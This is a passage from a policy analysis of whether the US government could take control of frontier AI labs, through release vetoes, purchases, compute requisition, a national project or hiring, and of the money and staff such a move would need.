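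- Industry influence counts against both, though it is probably better at stopping a seizure than a series of small measures. A seizure would unite investors, employees and rival companies against it. A testing arrangement is dull, and a large lab may even welcome one that smaller competitors find hard to meet. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that labs may accept a state shareholding of between 1% and 5% as political insurance, which would turn their influence into a bargain with the state.
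- Deregulatory politics counts against a licensing law and not much else. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with the security risks, and the action against Fable 5 followed within days. It isn't a dependable objection to ownership either, since the federal government now holds shares in 40 companies, by the count in Klaassen (2026), *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

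All six arguments support the prediction that the labs will stay in private hands, but the prediction that the companies will keep making the decisions rests mostly on the argument about open models, with some support from those about the shortage of experts and lobbying. That is a much weaker case, and it would fail if the best open models fell well behind the closed ones.

### Whether a veto is a takeover

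Sceptics can reply that the soft forecast succeeds only by counting weaker influence as a takeover. A tester who reports a problem, or a customer who places a large order, has not taken over the company. Hospitals buy most of what some medical suppliers make, but they do not run those suppliers.

Much of what the administration did in the autumn of 2026 supports this reply. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told them to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes, he argued that the two companies set the frontier themselves and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. An official who thought the state was directing the labs could hardly have written that.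 He also wrote "I don't see what you see in the lab", which suggests that he, at least, could not even see everything the labs were doing.

The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September also suggests that the state is not in command of its AI industry. Under the timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will form their own safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The labs choose the auditors, who need no government licence, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The government's civilian testing centre CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated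 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026).

The counterargument is that these are the wrong things to count, because what matters is who can stop a release. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as having shifted from ownership to authority. In June, two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government had not bought anything or passed a law. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the OpenAI case to show that Anthropic had not been singled out. Restrictions on two labs in one month are better evidence of a policy than restrictions on one lab that had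 quarrelled with the Pentagon, but two cases are still a small number.

Lawyers disagree about how solid this power is. Just Security argued in June that the executive order creates no licensing system, and that courts would quickly block any permit system not authorized by statute. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues, in effect, that the administration does not need a permit system, because it can call a model dangerous without publishing its reasons or meeting any fixed threshold, which leaves a company nothing to challenge in court. Cato also cites Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, who said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

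Cato overstates the point about courts, because a company can sue over an order that gives no reasons. But Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which companies normally sue agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. A lab that needs export licences, power connections and federal contracts also has good reason not to sue. Just Security is probably right about how a judge would rule, and Cato is probably right that such cases would seldom reach one.

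The informal route has been part of the forecast for some time. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading lab and politely asking to follow its progress, while mentioning that a formal process would be disruptive for everyone. The essay argues that existing laws on military technology are broad enough to make refusal foolish, so this arrangement could tighten as AGI came closer without any new legislation. Its legal argument is shaky, since the list of applicable laws comes from chatbots and the essay disclaims legal expertise. But the scene seems quite realistic after the GPT-5.6 episode.

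Still, release authority gives the government less power than its advocates sometimes suggest. An official could use it to block a model, but not to make the lab build a different one or make its researchers stay. A lab can also train a model and use it internally for months without releasing it, so a government that controlled every public release might still have no say over internal use. This matters a great deal if the most important use of advanced AI is to speed up AI research.

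A veto influences what a company builds, since companies don't want to spend billions on a product that officials will block. Drug companies design their trials around what the FDA will accept, but even after decades, few people call the FDA's power a takeover of the drug industry. The comparison seems about right for a veto held by a civilian department, but it would stop being right if the NSA held the veto and used it to keep the best models for itself. Security agencies would then control both access and release, which is everything a takeover involves except the choice of what to train.

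### How the forecast could be wrong

Almost anything a government does to an industry can count as a step towards controlling it. Kalash defines nationalisation to include equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence, export controls, the allocation of compute and national-security vetoes, and concludes that it "has already begun". By that definition, the nationalisation of farming and shipbuilding also began long ago. Convergence Analysis has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its levers of control start with ordinary reporting rules and one-off contracts. If those count, the forecast was already true when it was published.

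The claim that control grows with concern can also become circular. The 2023 Biden order made developers report safety tests and large computing clusters to the government. Under this forecast, such visibility measures should come first and stay, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew the rule that would have created an export-control category for model weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Both controls disappeared while the models kept improving. A defender can say that official concern fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026, which may well be true, but this only helps if there is some measure of concern other than the controls themselves.

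The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it leaves the final decision with the company, which would make the sceptics' description the better one, or requires approval, which would mean the rival forecast has already come true in part.

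The forecast needs a narrower form to be testable. A reasonable version would be that by 2030 federal officials can stop any US frontier lab from releasing a model, that they have used this power against several labs, and that the labs are still private. Several things would count against it:

- A lab releases a highly capable model over official objections and suffers no serious consequence.
- A court strikes down a release order, and Congress declines to supply the missing authority.
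- The government drops its pre-release checks after a change of president or a quiet year, as it dropped the reporting rules in 2025.
- The government seizes a lab outright without having tried the milder measures first. The sceptics would be wrong in that case too.

A takeover by security agencies needs a separate test, because a Commerce Department veto would satisfy this version of the forecast without being such a takeover. Evidence of one would be an intelligence or defence official who can overrule a lab about what it trains, or who can keep a finished model from everyone except the government.

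## Whether the government can match private money and computing power

The simplest argument against a takeover is that private companies spend so much on AI that no agency could build a rival to the frontier labs or afford to buy them. Private companies do outspend the government on AI, probably by more than most people think. But a government that wanted control could build its own labs, buy the existing ones or take charge of the computers they use, and these options would cost very different amounts.

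### What each side spends in a year

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, pay for much of the computing power behind American AI. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, the capital expenditure they forecast for 2026 when they reported results in October came to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry slows itself down. He is a commentator writing on his own site, but Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft.

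The biggest federal sum is in the Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for software that links the armed services' sensors and weapons. Of that, $46.0 billion would go over several years to a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of government computing infrastructure.

CAISI's budget is much smaller. It received $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the current figure as $11 million and the request for 2027 as $28 million.

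At about $730 billion a year, the four companies spend $2 billion a day, which gives a way to compare the sums:

| Federal item | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI and joint command, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 29 days |
| The AI Arsenal, included in the line above | $46.0 billion | 23 days |
| Putting AI into military systems, also included | $6.8 billion | 3 days |
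| Pentagon AI research, also included | $2.2 billion | 26 hours |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | 20 minutes |
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | 8 minutes |

The four private companies outspend the government by about twelve to one going by the Pentagon's total, or closer to sixty to one excluding the multi-year Arsenal. Some of the private money has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. The federal total is also incomplete, because it leaves out the Energy Department and because the intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on AI. But even if all the other agencies together spent as much as the Pentagon, the four companies would still be spending six times as much as the government.

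A ratio like this is a poor guide to what a takeover would need, though, because the cloud companies build mostly for their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agency that wanted its own frontier lab would have to match only one of them, which on those figures uses perhaps 7–10% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, so a lab's share would cost roughly $70–100 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $102.2 billion for aircraft in 2027. The estimate is rough and will go out of date, because the leading labs' share of the world's compute is growing each year. Still, it suggests that the government could build a frontier-scale lab if it made that a priority, even if it could not outbuild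 the whole industry.

### What it would cost to buy OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares on Nasdaq in November, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately, for a total of more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or run cloud services. So Anthropic raised nearly twice as much in a week as the Pentagon had requested for AI.

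The shares closed their first day at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives the company's value at that price as $1.3 trillion on the shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion if one also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay on the second basis. OpenAI has not listed, but was reportedly seeking investment at a value of $1.25 trillion. The sum is then:

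- Anthropic, $1.8 trillion, plus OpenAI, $1.25 trillion, makes $3.05 trillion.
- The Pentagon's whole 2027 request is $1.45 trillion, so the two labs would cost just over two years of it.
- The 2026 defence budget was $1.009 trillion, so they would cost three years of that.
- Buyers of listed companies usually pay a premium. At 30% the bill would be about $4 trillion.

The labs rent much of their computing power, so the $3 trillion would mostly buy code, weights, contracts and whichever employees chose to stay.

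A purchase differs from ordinary spending, however, because the Treasury would hold shares worth roughly what it had paid. A majority stake would cost about half as much as a full purchase. A minority stake, like the one the government took in Intel, would cost much less but would not bring control. Forcing the labs to sell wouldn't lower the price much, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property, and courts generally measure that by the market price, ignoring any fall that the taking itself caused.

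The main weakness of this calculation is that the price depends on investors' mood. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought Anthropic worth up to $2 trillion in early October. By November, after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion. The estimate fell by most of a year's defence budget in about a month, although what the company could do had not changed.

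In a real crash the price could fall much further. In September 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In return, it obtained 79.9% of AIG and the right to buy the same share of the other two for almost nothing. Schneier and Sanders have that kind of crisis in mind.

Sceptics who rely on the labs' high valuations are relying on the boom to last, and it has weak points. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital expenditure at five big cloud companies is on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in during the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion at the four largest spenders. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% of their value, about $500 billion, in one day in October after disappointing results.

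### What a Manhattan Project would buy

Instead of buying labs, the government could pay for a crash programme. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimate what this might achieve. They start from the shares of gross domestic product (GDP) spent on past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which would be about $122 billion of 2025 GDP. Spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8% during the Apollo programme, or $244 billion on the same basis.

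Their calculation for the Apollo case goes like this:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
2. In the first year a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, and it buys 30% more in each later year.
3. The project runs all the chips for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed.
4. The chips do the arithmetic at a lower precision, which doubles their output.

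The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations, nearly 6,000 times as large as GPT-4's, which took about 2.1 × 10^25. A programme funded at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would support a run half as large as the first.

Berg and Ho also estimated what the government could do without buying extra chips, by pooling the AI chips that American companies were already on course to buy. That would provide the equivalent of 27 million H100s and allow a training run of roughly 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure lies between the two estimates, at 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote. The machine would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think electricity would not stop the project, because power companies planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government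 could put its own orders first.

Berg and Ho do not predict that any of this will happen. They assume ample money and political support, and leave out the effect that such large orders would have on chip prices. That omission matters much more now than it did in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is nearly double Apollo's peak share, and companies reached it without a national project.

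A government programme of Apollo's size would therefore compete for chips with a private programme almost twice as big. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Alphabet has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases. An agency with $244 billion to spend would have to wait behind many earlier orders.

Berg and Ho estimate that putting existing American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, without any new building. That would bring progress forward by about a year. A national project could therefore get much of its benefit more cheaply, by pooling chips that others have already paid for.

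### The government's own machines

The government has owned powerful computers for as long as computers have existed, mostly for nuclear weapons work. El Capitan, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, was the fastest conventional supercomputer in the world when it entered service in late 2024. It has about 44,000 processors and cost about $600 million, which the four companies now spend in about seven hours. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis a few months earlier, started with about 100,000 chips of similar power. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has since doubled every seven months. By the summer of 2026, the leading private site was roughly twenty times as large as El Capitan.

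The Energy Department has turned to private partners for its larger AI systems. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with industry to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. That many chips would have matched the record in 2024.

The AI Arsenal is more ambitious. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon wanted close to $30 billion in 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. FedScoop gives the figure as $29.5 billion and quotes an official who called the result "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that money would buy the equivalent of 500,000 to 900,000 H100s, depending on how quickly prices fall. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster of 2026 would have the equivalent of about a million. So if the Pentagon spent the whole sum on one site, its machine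 would be about as big as those the leading labs were using when it made the request.

It would not keep that position for long. If the private record keeps doubling every seven months, a machine that matched the record when proposed but took two years to approve and build would open at about a tenth of the size of the largest. The Pentagon does not seem to be planning a single giant machine. FedScoop describes a set of secure data centres serving all the armed forces, while the department is adding commercial models to battle management and threat detection. These data centres would let the Pentagon run a lab's model on its own premises. It would then be less likely to need the lab's goodwill from day to day, but it would remain a customer rather than become a lab itself.

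The money is also uncertain. The $46 billion for the Arsenal belongs to a $350 billion part of the request that depends on a separate bill. Congress would pass that bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* reports that Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, doubted that this was the right way to fund the military. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Chris Coons, opposed the overall total. Khaleej Times describes a Democratic "tsunami" of candidates sceptical about data centres in the November midterms. If that is even partly right, a new Congress will not be eager to pay for government data centres.

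### How fast a budget can grow

Congress and the president set federal budgets and can change them. The best evidence is the Pentagon's request for 2027, which is $440.9 billion, or 44%, higher than the 2026 budget. In early 2026, all American investment in AI infrastructure was running at about $430 billion a year. An administration that felt able to request that much extra for defence could have requested enough to match the entire private build-out.

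The government had other priorities. It requested $87.2 billion for ships, $71.4 billion for nuclear forces and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, each more than the AI Arsenal would get over several years. The small federal share of AI spending mostly shows that officials have been content to let companies pay, as Tabarrok's electricity argument would predict, but it doesn't show what they would do if they were frightened.

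Frightened governments have spent on a larger scale than anything discussed here. American defence spending rose from under 2% of GDP in 1940 to more than a third in 1944. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. That sum would have covered most of the price of the two labs. Aschenbrenner relies on the 2020 example, and he seems to be right about the money.

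Governments can raise money faster than they can build data centres. NASA's spending peaked about five years after President Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the moon, and the Manhattan Project took about two years to reach full size under wartime conditions. Berg and Ho note that power stations of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, although they expect government backing to shorten this a lot. If the emergency were a war over Taiwan, the supply of new chips might collapse just as the money came through. A government in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to consider using existing data centres.

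### Computing power the state does not own

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defence, including by requiring a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. The Manhattan Project relied on a similar power, with an "AAA" rating that put its needs ahead of everyone else's. Agencies invoked the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, according to Berg and Ho.

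Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that the Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If a government project used this power to claim enough computing capacity, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private, but the result would look a lot like nationalisation. She adds that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

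The cost is lower than one might expect, because the government would pay for the use of the chips and not for the chips themselves. Suppose that it required cloud companies to provide the equivalent of a million H100s for 100 days, and paid them $2 per chip for each hour:

1,000,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2 = $4.8 billion

That is about a quarter of what the Pentagon wants in 2027 for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. At twice the hourly price, it would be about half. The sum is a minimum, because a lab also uses a great deal of computing power on experiments before a large training run, and then needs more to run the finished model. Still, a year of such work would cost tens of billions of dollars, not trillions. The sceptics' claim that the state can't afford frontier computing power seems wrong if the state can force companies to rent that power to it.

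The obstacles to requisitioning computing power are legal and political. The chips are already in use, and a lab, bank or hospital system that lost its capacity would quickly complain to Congress. The cloud companies would sue, or at least threaten to. These are good reasons to expect the government to hesitate in ordinary times, but they have little to do with how much money the companies have.

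### Whether a lab is like a steel mill

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, points out that governments have mostly used the Defense Production Act on heavy industry: steel and ships during the Korean War, aluminium and titanium later, and more recently medical supplies and minerals. jhallard argues that a frontier lab increasingly resembles a steel company. It needs land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and chips, and it uses large amounts of energy to turn raw data into a product that other industries depend on. A pure software company gives officials little to seize, because its assets are code and people.

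That gives the government leverage. Officials could start by persuading chip suppliers to serve a cooperative lab first, or by moving the lab's power connection up the list. More forcefully, they could seize gas turbines, cooling equipment or a working data centre and give them to another lab. New chip orders take months or years to have an effect, but jhallard thinks an existing data centre could be transferred within weeks if the lab receiving it knew how to run it.

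jhallard nonetheless concludes that coercion would probably destroy what the government wanted. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, so a lab depends on a few people's judgement, and those people can leave. The essay also traces a financial spiral through an invented scenario. A public fight with the government makes investors nervous, the lab's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise money for computing contracts that it signed when money was easy. Since the lab's failure would hurt the big cloud companies, the government guarantees its debts and takes board seats in return. It ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

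One part of this scenario has been partly tested. Writing after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026, jhallard expected investors to start pricing in political risk. In November, after that quarrel and the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic raised more money than any company had before in an initial public offering. Investors evidently either thought a damaging takeover unlikely or thought the company worth the risk. This is modest evidence for the sceptics, because investors backed their judgement with money, but it doesn't show how they would react to soldiers at a data centre.

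The comparison with steel works better for some parts of the industry than for others. A government that seizes a mill gets steel, which is the same whoever makes it. Computing power is nearly as interchangeable, since, as jhallard says, a rival lab would know at once what to do with extra chips. A lab's methods are not interchangeable, because much of the knowledge is in its employees' heads. Dependence on physical plant does make the industry easier to commandeer, but that plant largely belongs to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other data-centre owners. Officials could use it to cut off computing power to a lab that defied them, but not to make the lab produce a better model.

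### Where money still limits the security agencies

On these figures, the government can afford frontier AI. It could pay for one lab's worth of computing power with a few per cent of the defence budget, and it could requisition more. Money still limits the security agencies in two narrower ways.

The agencies can't control the labs by being their biggest customer. Lockheed Martin gets roughly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government, so it builds what the government wants. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October, according to a source that The Paypers cites, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At those rates, the two labs together take in about $83 billion a year. If the Pentagon gave them all of the $6.8 billion it has requested for putting AI into military systems, that would equal about 8% of their revenue. A lab could refuse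 a demand from a customer of that size and recover within a few months.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts AI, which private companies have led from the start, with nuclear energy, which the state led at first. Commercial demand therefore shapes what AI companies build. According to the paper, a provider could also become "too big to fail", which would further weaken the government's bargaining position. Forecasters who expect the labs to become something like defence contractors have to explain how that would happen while the Pentagon remains a minor source of their income.

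The agencies also can't pay for a takeover quietly. The Manhattan Project, which the Army kept from Congress, cost about $2 billion at the time. A project with the same peak share of GDP would cost $122 billion a year today, about 12% of the 2026 defence budget, and Congress would notice. To buy the labs, Congress would have to vote openly to spend several trillion dollars, probably during a boom in which millions of Americans own the shares through index funds.

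Anything on this scale therefore needs a president and a congressional majority willing to defend it in public, and no security agency can supply those by itself. This is a real barrier to the project Aschenbrenner describes, but a much weaker one to an order that moves a cloud company's chips to a government project for a few billion dollars, or to a rescue loan that comes with board seats after a crash.

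## Whether the agencies have the staff to run a frontier lab

Even if a president and Congress provided the money, the security agencies would need people who know how to train a frontier model, and very few such people work for the government. Tyler Cowen made this argument in a column for The Free Press in March 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic.

According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen accepts that top-down control built the atomic bomb, but says private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state directs far more of the economy. He puts this down to talent and pay, since the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and adds that governments have a poor record with large, advanced software projects. He expects that switching to bureaucratic procurement would wreck the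 companies making the progress and give competitors the lead.

This argument mainly explains why a takeover would be a mistake. The column's closing lines, which Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, recommend "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement" alongside faster development. The argument supports a forecast only if officials expect a takeover to fail and hold back for that reason, but governments quite often start projects they turn out to be bad at.

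Cowen also claims that the government's staff could not do the work and that the labs' staff would leave. The evidence for the claim about the government's staff is much better.

### Federal pay and the ways around it

Most federal office workers are on the General Schedule pay scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts the scale's top salary in Washington at $195,200 in 2025. A 1% raise took it to about $197,000 in 2026.

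According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Under the 2025 cap, those multiples come to about $390,000 and close to $1 million. jhallard thinks a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an obvious interest in making Meta look desperate.

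IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers above the General Schedule. Several laws allow agencies to do that, or to borrow people whom someone else pays:

| Route | Most a person can get | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | About $197,000 (2026) | Covers most professional staff |
| Senior scientific and technical posts | About $228,000 (2026) | Agencies must justify each post |
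| Critical-position pay | About $253,000 (2026), or more with the president's approval | 800 posts across the government |
| Special posts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | About $380,000 (2026) | Five posts |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | The person's existing salary | Up to four years; companies cannot lend staff this way |
| Manager on leave from a company, under the Tech Force programme | Federal pay, plus deferred pay from the company | Three or four people were joining in May 2026 |

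When the government pays the whole salary, even the most generous of these routes only roughly matches what a new PhD can earn at an AI company. The Army tried another way of borrowing staff in June 2025, when it swore in four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, as part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve. Officers serving part-time could hardly run a lab for an agency, though they can advise it.

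Slow hiring and secrecy are obstacles as well as pay, and pay may not be the main one for people earlier in their careers. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project says that about 11,000 technologists have told her organisation they would like to work in government. Many take other jobs while they wait for an offer. The Federation of American Scientists says some leading industry researchers have been seeking university posts at much lower salaries because they want freedom to choose their research and publish it. A secret project under the NSA would pay them less and also stop them publishing.

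### The staff the government has

CAISI is the obvious place to look for federal expertise in frontier models. IFP estimates that a technical employee there costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the centre's 2026 appropriation would pay for 28 people if none of it went to computing power. A separate federal loan would raise that to about 43. IFP's proposed $84 million budget would pay for roughly 185 people as well as computing and outside contracts. Aschenbrenner's state project would need a few hundred core researchers, and CAISI's staff test models that other people have trained.

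The centre seems to be limited more by its size and politics than by the quality of its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend. In April 2026 the government also recruited the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns as the centre's director, though sceptics say it can't recruit people like him. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its antipathy to Anthropic, according to Transformer.

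His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reports that the centre has also stopped publishing its research.

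The NSA is harder to assess because its staff numbers are secret, including those of the AI Security Center it set up in 2023. The agency employs many mathematicians and expert hackers, so the security agencies do have some technical depth. But the centre's job is to help protect American AI systems and understand how adversaries attack them, which is different from training a large model. The NSA also planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian staff in 2025, according to press reports at the time.

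Elsewhere in the government, technical staff have left in large numbers. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) says that the Trump administration's cuts pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their jobs in 2025. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, a team that helped other agencies build digital services, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). One research group at the tax agency told auditors that it had lost 63 people who worked on AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, lost more than a third of its workforce by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. It is now hiring again, and by September 2026 about 250 prospective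 recruits were waiting for security clearance.

The government's main answer is the US Tech Force, announced in December 2025. The Office of Personnel Management hoped to hire 1,000 early-career engineers, possibly by the end of March 2026. By May, 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put the number at about 500 in mid-November. That is one for every 40 technology workers who left. But it is also twice as many as the Biden administration hired in a year through its AI Talent Surge, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes the Pentagon's own branch of the programme.

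Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, far more than the $86,000 starting salary of an earlier federal scheme for young technologists. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that its applicants lacked the experience usual at their pay grade. Recruits serve for two years, and the first one at the personnel office had graduated the year before. They could help an agency use AI well but could not take over a training programme at OpenAI, and perhaps only a few dozen other people now in federal service could.

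### Foreign researchers and security clearance

Moving a lab into the security system would also mean deciding what to do about its foreign staff. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures overstate the problem for the labs by an unknown amount, because they include university researchers and because many of the researchers have since become American citizens. jhallard says that a meaningful share of frontier lab staff hold visas or dual citizenship.

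Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance. An agency that needs the rare skills of a foreigner, including a permanent resident, can grant limited access for a particular task, but not to top-secret material. Naturalised citizens and dual nationals can qualify for a clearance, but investigators examine their relatives and property abroad, and the checks often take months. A NIST advertisement for a research scientist at CAISI specified US citizenship, which goes beyond what secrecy requires.

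An agency that applied these rules to a whole lab would therefore immediately lose some of the lab's best people, or at least shut them out of the main project, as the June 2026 order did when it barred foreign staff from two Anthropic models. The agency could instead clear only some teams, but jhallard expects that this would split the workforce and slow communication, in an industry where labs measure their lead over one another in weeks.

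The Manhattan Project got around the problem by making exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still a citizen of Italy, then at war with the United States, when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Officials worried enough about espionage to take over a lab would probably give Fuchs's case more weight than Fermi's.

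The government also has the most power over foreign staff. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. jhallard suggests that officials could speed up visa renewals for labs that cooperate and slow them down for the rest, and grant exemptions from clearance rules in the same way. That might make a researcher stay, but it would also give every foreign researcher a reason to consider offers from London or Toronto.

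### Government laboratories without government staff

The best reply to Cowen is that the government never ran its nuclear weapons laboratories with civil servants. In 1943 the Army intended to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and the University of California employed them under contract instead. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

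Los Alamos and most other Energy Department laboratories still work in this way, which officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated":

1. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and pays the running costs.
2. It awards a contract to an operator, usually after a competition. A venture of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle now runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, another weapons laboratory.
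3. The operator employs the scientists, so the General Schedule and the civil-service hiring rules do not apply to them.
4. The sponsoring agency sets the goals and the budget, and the operator organises the work.
5. The government reimburses salaries up to a legal limit, $646,000 a person in 2024, and agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The operator earns a fee.

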